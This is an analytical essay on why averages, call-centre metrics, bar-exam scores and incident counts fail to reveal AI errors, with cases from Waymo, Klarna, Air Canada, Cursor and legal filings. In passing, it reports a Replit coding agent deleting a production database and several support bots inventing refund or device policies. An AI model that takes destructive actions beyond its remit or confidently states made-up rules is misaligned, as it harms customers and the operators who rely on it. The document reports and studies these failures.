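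Researchers can study fatal crashes indirectly. Waymo reconstructed past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but people had caused all of those crashes, so the simulation cannot reveal a kind of crash that only the software would cause.

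### School buses and stalled cars

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus in September 2025, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month.

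Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It told the regulator that it had updated every affected car by 17 November. In December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around buses, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

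Waymo's violations continued, and Austin's school district told CBS News that the company had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. By late January, cameras on the district's buses had recorded 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). In one earlier case, a car went past while a student was still in the road, School Bus Fleet reported, citing the district's records.

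On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix. The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

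Those incidents show that the November update did not fix the problem, though it may still have reduced violations. More of the school year came after the update than before it, Waymo was driving more miles, and people had started looking for violations, all of which could raise the count even if the update helped. The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a better measure of the update's effect.

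Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, so the violations it covered did not add to the company's crash rate. That rate would reflect the fault only after it led to a collision.

A licence test could easily have missed this fault too. An examiner who ticks the box as soon as the car stops for a bus would not see the car pull away a few seconds later. A test with a single bus would also probably miss a fault that appears only occasionally.

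Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. During an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, six vehicles passed the same stopped bus, and the investigators' map that School Bus Fleet published identifies one automated vehicle. Waymo's claim to do better than people may therefore be true. A school district could check it by using bus cameras to count violations by automated and human-driven vehicles, then dividing each count by the number of vehicles of that kind that met a stopped bus.

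Tickets normally record this sort of behaviour, so a human driver who keeps passing school buses builds up a record that courts and insurers can see. In California, though, police could issue traffic tickets only to a licensed human behind the wheel. newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse* (2026) reports that the state planned to close this gap in summer 2026 by letting police fine the manufacturer. Before then, a clean ticket record in California was not evidence that a driverless car obeyed traffic law.

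Crash rates also leave out most blocked streets. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and many Waymo cars stalled at about the same time. Waymo says its crash figures include cases where another vehicle hits a Waymo car that has stopped in the road. They don't include a stalled car that nobody hits, even if it delays an ambulance. One confused human driver seldom affects a city's traffic much, but cars that share software can all stop for the same reason. Counting stalls per mile wouldn't show this, because 100 stalls in a year give the same annual rate whether they are spread out or all happen in one evening.

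### Whether a better average is enough

Defenders of driverless cars can answer that these incidents are minor compared with the injuries the cars prevent. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more crashes with injuries, including 55 more with a serious injury or a death. An injury is just as bad for the victim when an ordinary human error caused it. This argument is very strong if the choice is between Waymo's fleet and average human drivers covering the same miles.

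A good average safety record is a weak reason to tolerate a particular hazard, because the average can improve while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, ten of them children at bus stops. A driverless fleet that replaced all those drivers might injure 180 people a year, 20 of them children at bus stops. Injuries would fall by 82%, but the risk to those children would double. Their parents could reasonably object that the children bear the added risk while most of the benefit goes to others.

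Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Children near school buses are such a small share of all pedestrians that doubling the risk to them would hardly change this comparison. Nothing in Waymo's record shows that the risk to these children has increased, but the overall figure can't rule it out.

The Austin school district's request that Waymo stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school posed a hard trade-off. Waymo's cars there have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. Moving a million miles of trips to average human drivers would cause about 2.7 extra injury crashes. The company can argue that a suspension would have injured more people than it protected. The district can reply that the extra crashes would be spread across the city, while the danger at the bus stop fell on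 children who had no say.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman points out that Waymo had alternatives to suspension. It could have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours, or used school bus tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses. Either measure would have kept most of the reduction in crashes. Koopman also asks whether people outside the company should have a part in such decisions, and how they can trust its next claim to have fixed a fault when, by his count, two fixes for this one have already failed.

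## Customer service figures and incident reports

A car crash usually leaves visible damage, but a false answer to a customer may leave no trace for weeks. In the meantime, the company's records show a short conversation with a satisfied customer.

### Four call-centre measures

Companies commonly judge a call centre by four figures:

- Handling time is the average length of a contact, from start to finish.
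- First-contact resolution is the share of problems that the first conversation solves. Companies can rarely observe this, so they count the customers who don't come back about the same issue within a set period.
- Containment is the share of contacts that an automated system closes without passing them to staff.
- Satisfaction is the average mark from customers who answer a survey afterwards.

A chatbot that confidently gives a false answer can score better on transfers, handling time, repeat calls and customer satisfaction than one that passes the question to staff. Suppose two chatbots each take 1,000 calls, and 50 of the callers ask something that neither chatbot can answer. Chatbot A transfers those 50 to staff, who spend 12 minutes on each. Chatbot B tells them an invented refund rule, and each call takes two minutes, like every other call. Within a week, ten of A's 50 callers ring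 back because staff need another document, while five of B's ring back because they have already discovered the error. A's 50 callers rate the service 4 out of 5 after their wait, B's 50 rate it 5, and all other callers rate it 4.5.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average handling time | 2.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| No repeat contact within a week | 99% | 99.5% |
| Containment | 95% | 100% |
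| Average satisfaction | 4.48 | 4.53 |
| Callers who heard a false rule | 0 | 50 |

A manager who saw only the first four rows would choose chatbot B.

Repeat contact is the most useful of the four measures for finding false answers, because customers who discover an error often complain. Its usefulness depends on how soon they discover the error. A customer who is told the wrong opening hours finds out the same day, but a false refund rule may not be discovered until after the trip.

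### Klarna's figures

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced its AI assistant's first-month results. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the announcement. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna also called the assistant "more accurate in errand resolution, leading to a 25% drop in repeat inquiries".

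None of these figures comes from checking whether the assistant's answers were correct. The accuracy claim rests on the drop in repeat inquiries, which could mean that the answers were better, or that customers believed false ones or gave up. The wording is easy to misread, and The Decoder reported that the *error rate* had fallen by 25%. The times are also hard to compare, because the third of chats that people handled may well have been the difficult ones.

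In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service after a pause of more than a year. Little evidence supports some readers' view that this was an admission that the chatbot had failed. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was testing remote workers who it hoped would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it already outsourced. Siemiatkowski also promised that customers could always reach a person. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that he later clarified his remarks and that Klarna was not giving up on AI.

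Siemiatkowski's statement is better evidence about how Klarna had judged its customer service than about the assistant's answers. He did not say whether "lower quality" meant false information, poor handling of difficult cases or that customers disliked talking to a machine.

### Experiments with live customers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomized experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The experiment covered 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. About half of the workers supervised an AI system that handled standard requests, and the others answered everything themselves.

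Chats became shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same issue within seven days. But ratings fell substantially for the kind of chat the AI system handled. Satisfaction scores can therefore reveal problems with an AI system, at least when customers notice them. A company-wide average would have hidden the drop in ratings, because fewer than 10% of chats were suitable for the system and service quality across all chats hardly changed.

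Wang and colleagues measured quality by customer ratings and repeat contacts, and both measures have weaknesses. Customers rated only 17% of chats. The repeat-contact rate was 43%, high enough that a few false answers would be hard to detect. If the system gave a false answer in 1% of chats and all of those customers came back, the rate would rise to 44% at most. Alibaba's software also alerted the supervisor when an issue was beyond the system's ability or a customer seemed frustrated, but a false answer that the customer believed would probably trigger neither alert.

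A more recent experiment did check the answers. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built a support agent for their company T-Tech's referral programme and tested several versions on real customers for nine days. Professional assessors checked a sample of the conversations for critical errors. One version was trained to imitate a stronger model. Two others were trained with rewards for stating facts supported by the company's records, and one of these was also rewarded for resembling the standard replies of human staff.

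| Version | Chats closed without staff | Change in staff time per customer | Critical errors in reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Rewards for supported facts and resemblance to staff | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Rewards for supported facts (final version) | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The imitation version and the final version score nearly the same on the usual company metrics, but in 10,000 chats the imitation version would make about 310 critical errors, compared with about 90 for the final version.

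When an AI judge compared replies with templates taken from staff answers, it preferred the version trained to resemble staff over the final version in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A company that scored its chatbots by how closely they followed good employees' sample answers would therefore have chosen the version that made three times as many critical errors as the final one.

The ordinary figures were a better guide when the systems differed more. In a second test, the final version of the agent replaced an older bot that followed fixed scripts. The share of chats closed without staff rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Assessors found an error of some kind in 9.3% of the new agent's reviewed chats and 25.9% of the old bot's. The new agent did better on both repeat contact and the expert check, so a company with no budget for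 assessors would still have made the right choice using repeat contact.

That test compared the agent with another bot, so it can't show whether human staff make fewer critical errors. Stoianov and colleagues found that about a quarter of the factual claims in staff replies were not fully supported by the records available to the agent. But staff could often see customer records that the agent could not, so this figure is not a human error rate.

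### Air Canada, Cursor and Replit

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling on the resulting dispute, quotes the chatbot as telling customers who had already travelled that they could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, as a page linked in the reply explained. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

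Moffatt's chat with the airline's chatbot would have looked like a success on a call-centre scorecard. The chatbot gave a clear answer without help from staff, and Moffatt booked a flight the same day. He applied for the reduced fare six days later, as the chatbot had advised, so that contact would have seemed normal too. The airline received the screenshot showing the error almost three months after the chat.

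A human representative may also have missed a chance to correct the mistake. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat to ask how large the discount would be, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal had no evidence about whether the representative mentioned that he had to apply before travel.

The ruling is weaker evidence of confabulation, because Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. The chat took place before ChatGPT's release, and the false advice could have come from a script that an employee had written incorrectly.

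Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, provides a clearer example. In April 2025 some customers asked why they kept getting logged out, and its AI support bot told them that a subscription covered only one device. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed. The bot had replied quickly and without help from staff, so handling time and containment would have looked normal. The company learned of the problem because customers complained in public, and some said they were cancelling.

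Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident outside customer service, in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. Output counts designed for programmers would not have revealed the danger, because an agent can finish dozens of changes in a day before it makes a disastrous one.

People have made the same mistake. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted the data on its main production database server while trying to fix a problem with a copy of the database, according to the company's account. The two incidents show that people and AI agents can both do this, but not which does it more often, since nobody has counted how many hours engineers and agents spend with access to such databases.

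### What the bar exam leaves out

American lawyers generally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile. News reports repeated that the model had beaten 90% of candidates.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that that percentile was probably based on results from the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez estimated the same score's percentile in other groups.

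| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat the July exam | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

Compared with people who went on to qualify, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at the essays. Even the essay score is doubtful, because Martínez found problems in how the people who ran the test graded the essays. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.5's grades on law school finals ranged from A+ to B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

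Even a corrected percentile on the bar exam doesn't measure whether a model invents precedents, the earlier court decisions that lawyers base their arguments on. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions, where a candidate can't invent a case. Another part is a practical exercise that comes with a "Library" of all the legal authorities a candidate needs. According to the instructions from NCBE (2023), the body that writes the exam, some of these cases may be fictional. Candidates therefore have to use precedents in the exercise but don't have to find real ones.

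This is a sensible way to examine law graduates, who know that inventing a judgment could end a career.

Candidates can invent legal authorities in an essay exam, but graders may not remark on it. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), seven law academics graded 189 answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent mentioned in the answers and found that 295 of 441 mentions of precedents were false, as were 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws. The academics commented on 104 of the answers, but only seven comments concerned invented authorities. Comments were optional, so the academics may have noticed more than they wrote down.

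The grades didn't reliably show which models made the most false mentions. When the models had no examples or legal texts to work from, o3 had the highest average score, 29.8 out of 100, but also the highest share of false mentions, 35%. GPT-4o scored 16.2, with 12% false mentions. Claude 3 Opus, given example answers and the relevant laws, had the best overall score, 37.1, and the lowest share of false mentions, 5%. Supplying the laws reduced false mentions for all three models, so a model's results on an exam that provides sources may be a poor guide to how it behaves without them.

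### Invented citations in court

The best-known failure in practice is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that a passenger's lawyers cited at least six judgments that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponents and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. By common measures of a lawyer's output, such as hours billed or documents filed on time, the work would have looked normal.

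*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) involved people representing themselves, and 18% involved lawyers. In most cases, therefore, no qualified person had checked the model's work before it reached the court.

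The lawyers' cases are more worrying for an employer, because a trained person had a duty to check and didn't. Some of these lawyers were also dishonest, which is human misconduct rather than an AI error. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered before a hearing that his AI-generated citations were false, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern. Colorado suspended him from practice.

### Why a count is not an error rate

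Incident reports can establish that a failure exists and that it got past the checks in place at the time. *Mata* is enough to refute anyone who says that lawyers will always notice an invented judgment. But a list of cases can't reveal how often the failure happens. The number of court decisions about invented citations depends on at least four things:

count = filings written with AI × share that still contain a false citation when filed × share of those that someone notices × share of those that a court writes about

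Only the second factor describes how often false citations reach a court, and even that depends on how carefully people check the model's work. Nobody knows the first factor. If people had used AI for a million filings, 2,334 cases would be about one in 430, and if they had used it for 20 million, about one in 8,600. The true number of false citations must also be higher than the recorded number, because a citation that nobody questions never enters the database.

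The trend is uncertain for the same reason. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain the decline, and that there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right. If AI-assisted filings rose by 20% between the first and third quarters and courts caught the same share of errors, the rate of false citations per filing fell by about 32%. But if judges became a fifth less likely to write about such errors, the rate may not have changed.

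Some errors may also have become harder to spot. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real case cited for something it does not support. A clerk can catch an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim. Demir also cites research in which invented citations did not consistently become rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models, though the newest model it mentions, GPT-5.1, is about a year old.

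The database cannot show whether people do worse without AI, because Charlotin leaves out false citations unrelated to AI. Lawyers misquoted and misread cases long before language models existed. For a fair comparison, researchers could check every citation in two random samples of filings, one from before 2022 and one from this year. The early sample would provide the missing human error rate, and neither sample would depend on which errors judges noticed.

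Controlled tests can already measure one part of the problem. Demir used 5,314 questions in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks the ruling that the passage cites. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right ruling with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six language models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 38%, although it had been right 88.2% of the time on the original test. The right ruling was always available on that test, so the score didn't measure how often the model would pick a ruling when none was right.

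These were mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, and no lawyers took the test, so the figures don't predict what a law firm would see with a stronger model. They do suggest that checking answers against a second model could partly remedy the errors. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model, built to estimate probabilities instead of writing text, chose the same option. This halved the number of wrong citations. Questions on which the two models disagreed went to a person, including some that Gemini had answered correctly.
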